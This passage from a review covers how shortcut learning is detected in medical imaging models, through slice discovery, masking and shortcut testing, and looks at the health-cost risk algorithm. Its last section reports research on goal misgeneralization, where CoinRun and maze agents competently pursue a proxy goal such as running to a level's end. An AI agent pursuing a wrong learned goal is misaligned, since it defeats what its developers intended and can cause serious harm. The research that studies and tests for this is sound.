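| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 73% may be slightly too high, because Domino used CLIP to form the groups and the researchers also used it to find the photographs for checking.

For groups found by the two discovery methods, descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct (rank correlation 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these groups. This matters because developers of such methods have often treated a group that is easy to describe as a success.

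Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select errors from within a larger group. Suppose a model misses 30 of 300 trains in snow, the same rate as for trains in general. A method that searches for errors could group those 30 photographs. Anyone who looked at them would see snow in every one and might wrongly conclude that snow makes the model more likely to miss trains.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of them, all three descriptions were different. Radiologists might do better with X-rays because of their training, or worse because the features are subtler.

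Naming a group after its recorded attributes can mislead in the same way. Bissoto and colleagues characterised their groups by attributes that were much more or less common inside the group than outside it, after correcting for multiple comparisons. In one group, which contained many men and many patients with a high body mass index, the model's sensitivity was 0.10. The researchers suggest that doctors should assess such patients themselves. But sensitivity was 0.48 among all men and 0.47 among morbidly obese patients, about the same as in the whole test set.

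The names also imply that the model does worse on older patients, because sensitivity was 0.17 in a group where older patients were common. But sensitivity was 0.45 among all patients over 60. Doctors who used these names to decide which patients to review would probably review many on whom the model does no worse than usual.

Some groups had no clear name. Two of them had similar attributes, mainly tubes and other support devices, but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

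### From drains to heart-monitor cables

Olesen and colleagues give a more convincing example of how a discovered group can lead to a proxy. They took their vectors from the model under test and clustered positives and negatives separately. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability of disease and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none).

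For collapsed lungs, their search again pointed to chest drains. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite of the pattern a shortcut would produce, but this is probably a mistake, because the model consistently gave higher scores to images with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

The researchers then used the drains to explain why the model performed differently for men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on ordinary test sets (*p* < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both (*p* > 0.1). This is consistent with drains causing much of the gap, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

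They also searched for a proxy in a model that detects atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung is deflated. When they looked through the best and worst clusters, they noticed the cables of heart monitors. They labelled 100 images from each cluster:

| Images | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

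A model that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern, since it would do badly on healthy patients with cables and on affected patients without them. Finding this pattern took only 400 labels. But the labelled images came from the same clusters that had suggested the idea, and patients with cables probably differ from other patients in many ways. Adding or removing cables in new images would be a stronger test.

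### Grouping images by the regions a model relies on

A cluster of errors doesn't show which part of the image caused them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, cluster attribution maps instead, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Their method, published in August, compares three models:

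- the model under test;
- a model trained for the same task on balanced data, in which the suspected proxy says almost nothing about the label;
- a model trained to recognise the proxy itself.

For each image, the researchers divide the three maps into squares and rank the squares by their contribution. They then correlate the tested model's ranks with the proxy model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranks can explain. A high correlation suggests that the tested model relies on the same regions as the proxy model. They calculate a second correlation with the balanced and proxy models swapped, to measure how much the tested model relies on regions that are useful for the task. The squares that contribute most to each correlation form two new maps, and the method sorts the images into eight groups according to recurring patterns in these maps.

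Achara and colleagues tried this on five image collections in which they had deliberately created strong associations. In the chest X-rays, 90% of the women in the training data had fluid around the lungs and 90% of the men did not. The patterns linked to sex were concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, and those linked to the task in the lungs.

To test the patterns on images that had not been used to find them, the researchers split each test set in half at random, five times. They used one half to find the patterns and measure each pattern's error rate, then ranked the images in the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, depending on the collection and the type of network. The best result was for birds on land and water backgrounds, where the model misclassified 40% of the selected images, compared with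 11% of all images.

The patterns may not be needed to find errors, since ranking images only by how weakly the tested model agreed with the balanced model found more errors in nine of ten comparisons. The patterns are more useful for showing a person where in the image to look. The selection was only partly stable. Models trained separately on the same task shared between 26% and 53% of their selected images, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

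The method needs labels for the suspected proxy to train the balanced and proxy models, so it can't discover a proxy that nobody has thought of. Achara and colleagues suggest running ordinary slice discovery first to find candidate proxies.

### Predicting the missing labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, start from named attributes instead of unnamed clusters. Their method, CAPRA, published in July, predicts attributes such as age, image quality and type of camera from each image, and uses the predictions to form groups. A small set of images with the true attributes serves to correct overconfident predictions. The corrected probability that an image has value *v* of an attribute is

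q(v) = (1 − λ) × p(v) + λ × C(v̂, v)

where p(v) is the network's probability, after a first adjustment that makes it less extreme, and v̂ is its most likely value. C(v̂, v) is based on how often labelled images with that prediction really had the value *v*. Suppose the network is 95% sure that an image is out of focus, but only 70% of the labelled images with that prediction were. With λ = 0.5, the corrected probability is 82.5%. CAPRA learns the correction from some patients and applies it to others, so that no patient's own labels influence their result.

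Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with those from two methods that don't use named attributes. One clusters image vectors, and the other, ExMap, clusters attribution maps. The table shows how often each method's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to the model's errors. It also shows the performance gap between the groups, in percentage points.

| Groups based on | Retina: agreement | Retina: gap | Skin: agreement | Skin: gap | Chest: agreement | Chest: gap |
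|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | 100% | 4.9 | 100% | 33.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Image vectors | 37.6% | 38.6 | 29.1% | 51.0 | 72.2% | 81.3 |
| ExMap | 37.4% | 36.3 | 27.8% | 51.4 | 84.2% | 63.1 |
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 19.0 | 81.7% | 10.8 | 70.5% | 22.5 |

CAPRA recovered the recorded groups much better than simple clustering in the retina and skin images, but slightly worse in the chest X-rays, where the attribute was the direction of the X-ray beam. Its estimates of the gap between groups were unreliable even where its groups closely matched the recorded ones, because the estimate was about four times too large in the retina images and only a third of the true size in the skin images. In the chest X-rays, the clusters of image vectors differed by 81.3 points while the recorded groups they partly matched differed by 6.3, which suggests that slice discovery in general can greatly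 overstate a gap.

Li and colleagues ran an external check on retina photographs from a handheld camera, which they had kept out of calibration, tuning and model selection. A classifier retrained with the full method reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 66.8% for a simpler version. The reported uncertainty was about 3 points for each, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The check also tests the retrained classifier, not whether the groups were right. CAPRA can save much of the labelling, but someone still has to name every attribute in advance.

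### What a search can miss

A search can only separate cases whose vectors differ, so what it finds depends on the network that produces them. Bissoto and colleagues found gaps of similar size with CLIP and BiomedCLIP, but in different groups. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none of the CLIP groups. Only CLIP produced a group with a high body mass index, and BiomedCLIP produced one with older patients. Vectors from the model under test are more likely to contain the information that model uses, but they may mix a proxy with signs of the disease, since both push the model's answer in the same direction. Olesen and colleagues add that some proxies may be invisible to people, in which case even a perfect cluster would be hard to name.

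Rare subgroups can disappear into larger clusters. Suppose a model gets 10% of 25 unusual images right, and the search places them in a cluster with 500 ordinary images on which it is 90% accurate. The cluster's accuracy is then 86%, and 15 random groups of that size would typically show a gap at least as large as this 4-point drop. Using more clusters might isolate the 25 images, but it would make each result noisier and add more comparisons to correct for and more groups for someone to look through.

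A proxy that is present in every case can't form its own cluster, because there are no cases without it to compare. A search also can't expose a proxy that always matches the label, because any split would need cases where the two differ.

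## What a performance gap does and does not show about the learned target

Poor performance on a subgroup is evidence that a model relies on a proxy, much as a positive blood test is evidence of a disease. The result is a false positive when the gap has some other cause, and a false negative when a model relies on a proxy but shows no gap. Suppose that 20 of 100 models rely on a suspected proxy (the numbers here are invented). Of those 20, 16 show a gap, and 32 of the other 80 show one for unrelated reasons. Finding a gap then raises the chance that a model relies on the proxy from 20% to only 33%, and finding no gap lowers it to about 8%.

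### Gaps without a proxy

Some groups contain harder cases, such as the subtle hip fractures that the Adelaide model often missed. Difficulty can also differ for administrative reasons. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of places with different rules for referring patients for ultrasound. Where patients are referred later, the disease is more advanced and presumably easier to see, so even a model that detects only the disease would have higher sensitivity there.

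Labels can also be less accurate in one group than in another. In another of their examples, a language model extracts labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others. Even a perfect detector would then appear to do worse in the groups with less accurate labels, as it would on the mislabelled X-rays without drains.

Label errors in the training data can cause a real gap. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, Jones and Glocker randomly relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on correct labels. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. The AUC for recognising a patient's sex, for example, was 0.64 in one set of retina photographs and 0.99 in one set of chest X-rays. Where the AUC for recognising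 the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the affected group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the group with the wrong labels did worse.

A processing error can produce the same kind of performance gap as a scanner shortcut. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that performance was 6% lower on scans from Fujifilm machines than on scans from the manufacturer with the best results. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that some original Fujifilm images were wrongly tagged as "derived".

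Differences in case mix can also affect the AUC. The groups that Bissoto and colleagues discovered among chest X-rays had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.89, while groups defined by recorded attributes had AUCs from only 0.82 to 0.88. Their search grouped images with similar predictions, so a discovered group may have few pairs of an obvious positive and an obvious negative. Those pairs are the easiest to rank, so the group's AUC can be low even if the model handles every image the same way.

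Groups can also have different error rates at the decision threshold even when the model ranks patients equally well within each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in two hospitals. Within each hospital, the AUC did not differ significantly between race groups for any classifier. The false-positive rate differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital (by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding) and for 54 in the other (by a median of 6).

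This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall. That could happen because the model raises scores when a proxy is present, or because patients without the target disease have more signs of other illnesses in one group than in the other. Lotfinia and colleagues got the same result with 299 further classifiers, including some that used a network with random weights, so the cause is probably in the images and labels rather than in what the networks had learned before.

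### What the best possible predictor would show

Pfohl and colleagues ask which performance gaps would remain if a model were as good as possible. For each patient, their ideal predictor outputs the true proportion of people with the same recorded characteristics who are ill. Even this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the situations they study.

Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on whether a patient has high blood pressure. In each of two hypothetical clinics, 60% of patients with high blood pressure have the disease, and 10% of the others do. The ideal predictor assigns those groups risks of 60% and 10%, and doctors act on any risk above 50%. Each clinic has 1,000 patients, but 100 have high blood pressure in clinic A and 500 in clinic B.

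| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure: ill, healthy | 60, 40 | 300, 200 |
| Normal blood pressure: ill, healthy | 90, 810 | 50, 450 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 86% |
| Specificity | 95% | 69% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 60% | 60% |

Sensitivity in clinic A is less than half that in the other clinic, although the disease works the same way in both and no predictor with the same information could do better. The gap arises because most ill patients in clinic A have normal blood pressure.

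A tester can check this explanation by reweighting clinic B's patients to match the mix in clinic A. Each patient with high blood pressure then counts as 0.2 patients, and each of the others counts as 1.8. The 300 ill patients with high blood pressure count as 60 and the 50 ill patients without it count as 90, so sensitivity falls to 40%, the same as in clinic A.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to predict when such balancing should work. The arrow usually runs from a patient's characteristics to the outcome in prognosis, and from the disease to the image in diagnosis. Each direction allows two simple ways for groups to differ:

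| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | What should agree for the ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' characteristics (covariate shift) | Risk for given characteristics | Calibration, and all measures after balancing the characteristics |
| Risk for given characteristics (outcome shift) | Patients' characteristics | Nothing in particular |
| How common the disease is (label shift) | How ill and healthy patients look | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC |
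| How ill or healthy patients look (presentation shift) | How common the disease is | Nothing in particular |

The table applies to a predictor whose only information about group membership comes from the listed characteristics or the image. An ideal predictor that also uses the patient's group should be well calibrated for every group in all four situations, but its sensitivity and specificity may differ between groups in any of them.

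Images often reveal a patient's group even when the model isn't given the group label, and Pfohl and colleagues show that the ideal predictor then behaves much as if it had the label. Jones and Glocker's networks recognised whether a patient was white from chest X-rays with AUCs of about 0.94 and 0.95. If a disease is more common in one group, even an ideal chest X-ray model may therefore give that group higher scores and more false alarms, a pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found. Such a model uses group membership as a proxy and is still the best predictor for those data. Whether this is harmful depends partly on whether the difference in prevalence is the same where people use the model.

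Balancing groups against each other is also a poor way to look for shortcuts. This comparison balances one clinic against another on everything the model uses, whereas the matched test sets for hip fractures balanced positives against negatives. If risk depends on the model's inputs in the same way in both clinics, any model will then perform equally in both, however bad it is. A model that relied entirely on chest drains would show no performance gap if the drains were among the balanced inputs. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that a controlled comparison can't necessarily distinguish a poorly fitted model from the ideal one.

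The comparison is more useful for learning about the data. In Californian census records, balancing people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance differences between racial groups in predicting an income above $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's race also improved predictions for nearly all groups. This suggests that the other recorded characteristics left out something relevant that differed between the groups.

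Someone still has to choose the causal diagram. Jones and Glocker point out that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same data equally well, and a measure appropriate under one may be inappropriate under another.

### When the data leave out some patients

These predictions also assume that the data represent the people the model is meant for. Suppose that half of patients with a certain finding have the disease, whether or not they have insurance. A hospital's dataset includes 80% of the healthy patients, but only 50% of the ill patients with insurance and 25% of the ill patients without it. (Pfohl and colleagues use these inclusion rates in one of their simulations.) In the dataset, 38% of the insured patients and 24% of the uninsured patients are ill.

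A model that fits this dataset perfectly will assign a risk of 38% to insured patients and 24% to uninsured patients, although the true risk in both groups is 50%. Tests on held-out patients from the same dataset will confirm both figures, so the model will appear well calibrated in each group while underestimating the risk for everyone, especially the uninsured.

The harm from selection depends on what determines who enters the data. If inclusion depends only on characteristics that the model uses, the ideal predictor stays correct for the whole population. If inclusion depends only on whether a patient is ill, the ideal predictor that uses group membership will be miscalibrated, but to the same extent in every group. If inclusion depends on illness together with group membership or other characteristics, the errors can differ between groups. Determining which case applies requires knowing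 how patients entered the dataset, which can't be learned from the data alone.

### Proxies without a gap

A shortcut that works equally well in every group leaves no performance gap. For example, splitting results by sex won't reveal that a model detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax if that shortcut works equally well for men and women. The effects of two shortcuts can also cancel out and leave no gap, even when the results are split by the right variable.

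Suppose a model detects half of all collapsed lungs from their appearance alone, but 90% when the X-ray also shows a chest drain or the emergency department's printed marker, because it has learned to treat both as signs of the condition. The test set contains 200 patients with collapsed lungs: 100 with drains, all from the wards, and 100 without, all from the emergency department. The model detects 90 in each group, so comparing the groups shows no gap in sensitivity. In a clinic where patients have neither a drain nor the marker, it would detect only half of the cases. Splitting the test set by both drain and marker would reveal this only if some patients had neither.

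Errors that the labels and the model share are harder to find, because even a test set with every combination of drain and marker would not expose them. Jones and Glocker could measure the damage from their altered labels only because they had kept the correct labels for testing.

### The health-cost case

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* documents such an error in a commercial algorithm that US hospitals were already using. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Health systems used the score to choose patients with complex needs for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, they applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

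Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared Black and white patients with similar scores:

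| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs for Black and white patients were within 5% of each other, so the score looked well calibrated for both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

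The algorithm predicted cost, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper attributes this gap to barriers such as transport and competing demands on poor patients' time, and to discrimination and mistrust in health care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

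The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models that differed only in their label. Here are the results for the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

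| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other two columns changed less. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

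The split by race found almost nothing until the researchers added a second measure of the programme's purpose. The number of diagnosed illnesses is also an imperfect measure of health, since people who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed disease. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so the true difference in health may have been even larger. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results are less affected by this problem, so their agreement with the diagnoses is reassuring.

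### Changing how much a model encodes

When the labels are sound and a gap remains, testers can look for its cause by changing the model. Brown and colleagues did this by varying the age information in their acne and chest X-ray models, a method they call shortcut testing.

The experiment uses a network that turns each X-ray into a list of features, with one output for the disease and another for the patient's age. During training, a chosen factor multiplies the age output's adjustments to the shared network. A positive factor strengthens the age information in the features, a negative one weakens it, and zero gives an ordinary disease model. The experiment included 125 models, with five random seeds for each of 25 factors.

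To measure how much age information each model encoded, they froze its features and trained a simple predictor to estimate age from them. The predictor's average error could range from about 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the average age. They measured the performance gap as how steeply sensitivity and the false-positive rate changed with age, then correlated that gap with the predictor's error.

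The main evidence that the method works comes from a check on models that detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers removed some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the association between age and fluid:

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age error and performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 (not significant) |
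| Original | 3 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11 years | −0.668 |

A negative correlation means that models with less age information had smaller gaps. The correlation was strongest where the researchers had created the strongest proxy and absent where they had removed the proxy, as one would expect if the method detects shortcuts.

The amount of age information alone would not have identified the unfair models. Among models with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

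Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 study in which the models best at recognising demographic attributes also had the largest performance gaps between groups. This correlation suggests that the models used demographic shortcuts, but the case is weaker because the models may have differed in other ways. The researchers reduced the gaps by retraining, but some of the retrained models again showed large gaps on X-rays from other hospitals. A gap that closes at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer has a problem.

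Shortcut testing is also easier to interpret when reducing a model's information about age or race barely lowers accuracy. In the original data on fluid, models with less age information were slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so some of that information may have been useful for diagnosis. For enlarged hearts, some models were fairer across racial groups and just as accurate as the ordinary model, so Brown and colleagues had better reason to call the use of race a shortcut.

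The test needs a recorded attribute and enough patients to measure the gap reliably. It can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. A hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't run the test, because it requires retraining the model. Editing the images, as with the ink on moles, would avoid the need to retrain. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper, presents a tool for making synthetic changes to chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts.

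### Hiding the relevant anatomy

In masking, testers hide the part of the image where the disease should be visible and check whether a model can still predict the disease. They need to know which part that is, but they don't need a list of suspected proxies.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained one network on full images and others on images with either the lungs or everything else blacked out. The mask either followed the outline of the lungs exactly or was a rectangle around them.

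The network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 for fluid around the lungs when the researchers hid the lungs, but only 0.47 when they showed nothing but the lungs. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the fluid collects around the lungs, and an exact outline may hide the lungs but leave some of the fluid visible. When the researchers showed a whole rectangle containing the lungs and the area right next to them, the AUC was 0.91. A network trained only on full images may also respond unpredictably to large black areas.

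Hiding the whole rectangle is a stricter test because it also removes the lungs' outline and immediate surroundings. Networks trained and tested on such images still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the X-ray must contain a lot of information associated with these diseases. This does not show that a network trained on full images uses that information, because its input also includes the lungs.

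The researchers also tested all the networks on full X-rays from the NIH. The one trained without the rectangle had an AUC of only 0.58 for fluid, as expected if it had relied on features specific to the first collection. But the network trained on the lungs alone did even worse, at 0.53, and the one trained on full images fell to 0.72. So poor performance on outside data is not specific to networks that learned shortcuts. The networks trained on masked images may also have done worse partly because they were not trained on full ones.

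Masking can also miss a shortcut inside the relevant anatomy. In retina photographs, doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, and those trained and tested without it had 0.58, which seemed normal. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Yet when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. This change also reveals more of the surrounding retina, so it isn't quite the same as giving a patient a larger disc. Still, the result suggests that the networks used size as a cue, which could harm populations whose discs are typically larger or smaller.

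### Knee X-rays and beer

Another way to find out how well a network can do without learning the intended target is to train it on a target that the image can't show. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper, calls it moderate.

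In Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers said the predictions of diet were neither chance nor a hidden truth about knees. According to Dartmouth Health, networks in such studies often use differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites. Knees may also reveal a patient's age, sex and weight, which could be related to diet. In either case, the network predicts diet from something associated with it.

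The study shows that an above-chance score on held-out images does not establish that the image contains a sign of the target. As a control, developers could train a network on an implausible label from their own dataset. If it did well, they would know that indirect cues were available. A poor score would not rule out indirect cues to the disease, which might still have stronger links to the scanner or the site than the implausible label does.

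The attempts to remove these cues had only marginal success, because networks deprived of one cue learned another that they had previously ignored. A developer who finds a gap, removes its cause and retrains the model therefore has to test again for other proxies. Repeating only the original split could show that the gap has closed even though the new model relies on a different proxy.

### Where attribution maps disagree with subgroup results

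An attribution map can highlight the right region even when the model has learned the wrong feature of it. *Mask of Truth*, the 2025 journal version of the masking study, gives the example of glaucoma, where a map may correctly highlight the optic disc although the network is using the disc's size. Chest drains pose a similar problem because they often lie close to the collapsed lung, so a map that highlights that area could come from a model that detects either one. Splitting the results by whether a drain is present could still show a large performance gap.

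Maps can also make a prediction appear to have an anatomical basis when it has none. The knee networks produced maps for the refried-bean predictions too, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious. When a map and a subgroup result conflict, the subgroup result is usually better evidence of which feature matters, provided that the groups differ mainly in that feature. The map is more useful for deciding where to look next.

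People often inspect maps one image at a time, which makes it easy to pick striking examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the maps from a whole test set into one ranking of image regions. It compares these rankings across three kinds of model (tested, balanced and proxy), which the team also used in later work on shortcut groups. A permutation test then estimates whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance. In photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between rankings reflected how strongly the attribute was associated with the label in training.

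Achara and colleagues describe this as correlational evidence, since two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. They also weakened the suspected regions' influence when the model was in use, which improved accuracy in the worst-performing group. This is better evidence that the regions contributed to the gap, because changing the model's use of them changed the gap. It still doesn't identify the feature within those regions that caused the errors.

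## Testing agents for the wrong goal

A classifier gives one answer per case, which testers can compare with a label, but an agent takes a series of actions, and testers see only those actions and the reward it collected. For an agent, a test case is a situation, such as one level of a video game, and a subgroup is a kind of situation, such as all the levels in which the coin is not at the end. Testers can still compare rewards between subgroups, but a low reward is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to handle the situation or may be handling it well while pursuing a different goal.

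Langosco and colleagues argue that the second failure may be more dangerous. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Measuring two returns

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Testers can compute two returns from the same recorded behaviour. The true return uses the reward that the developers intended, and the proxy return uses a made-up reward for the suspected proxy goal. For an agent that should collect a coin but may have learned to run to the end of the level, the possible results look like this:

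| Agent | True return, coin at the end | True return, coin elsewhere | Proxy return, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the coin | High | High | Low |
| Runs to the end | High | Low | High |
| Gets stuck when the coin moves | High | Low | Low |
| Gets stuck everywhere | Low | Low | Low |

When the coin is elsewhere, the true return shows that something is wrong, and the proxy return shows whether the agent is still competent.

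Langosco and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent was pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent was following some arbitrary rule, averaging over many possible goals in the first case and many possible rules in the second. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable if it was pursuing a goal.

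The researchers checked the definition on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. After the goal had moved, a path to its old location was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation. A path that got stuck after the starting point had moved had a calculated probability of only 7% of coming from a goal-directed agent. The researchers generated these paths as illustrations, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, testers usually have to guess the proxy goal and measure its return.

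### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues provided the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random reachable places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level, often running past the coin.

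They then trained more agents with the coin moved in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further.

The researchers measured how often agents died or got stuck in levels like those used in training. Separately, they measured how often agents reached the end without the coin in levels with the coin in a random place. An agent that died on the way did not count as pursuing the wrong goal, so incompetence could not inflate the second figure. But the first figure gives little evidence about whether moving the coin also makes agents more likely to get stuck.

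An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than estimated, so they were probably not completely indifferent to it.

"Run to the end" is also ambiguous, since it could mean moving right or going to the wall. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The critic, a second part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies. A test that separates the intended goal from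 one suspected proxy may leave several others untested.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the trials where the red line was not in the way. This is a failure only if the developers cared about the shape and not the colour, and the training reward had never specified which one mattered.

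### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues precisely define distinguishing cases for agents. A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount, *C*.

The word "some" matters because an agent with the wrong goal can still do well on a distinguishing level. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse should find cheese but may learn to look for a dish. If walls cut the mouse off from the dish, every behaviour is an equally good attempt to reach it, including going straight to the cheese. An agent that prefers dishes might therefore get the full reward, even though the level is distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese instead, no agent can get any reward,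 and the level is non-distinguishing wherever the dish is. The paper therefore uses a simpler and only approximately correct label, based on whether the cheese and the dish are in different places.

Their first theorem concerns the standard approach of training to maximise average return. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average, so suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any agent within ε of the best average. By the theorem, if the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training could accept an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, that agent's average true return there will be more than β × *C* below the best possible.

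For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training accepts any agent within 0.01 of the best average. By definition, an agent that ignores the cheese does as well as possible in the other 99% of levels. At worst it gets nothing in the remaining 1%, which lowers its average by 0.01, so training can accept it. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, the same agent loses more than 0.45.

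The theorem shows that training could produce such an agent, but not that it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents in three small mazes, with distinguishing levels making up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training mix. They tested each agent on 256 levels from a generator that mostly produces distinguishing levels.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training |
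|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares than these, the agents' true return on the test levels fell. The researchers then checked that incompetence was not the cause. The agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels their proxy return rose as their true return fell.

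For keys and chests, a sensible proxy reward was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels had ten keys and only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had collected some it couldn't use. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests also did worse when keys were scarce. This gap had nothing to do with a proxy, since the agents had never encountered levels with few keys.

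The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other systems. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. In the dish environment, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input to encourage the agent to rely on it, and a different encoding might have changed the threshold. A 10% share would also be hard to reach in most training data, especially if nobody knows which situations are distinguishing.

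### A map of returns by cheese position

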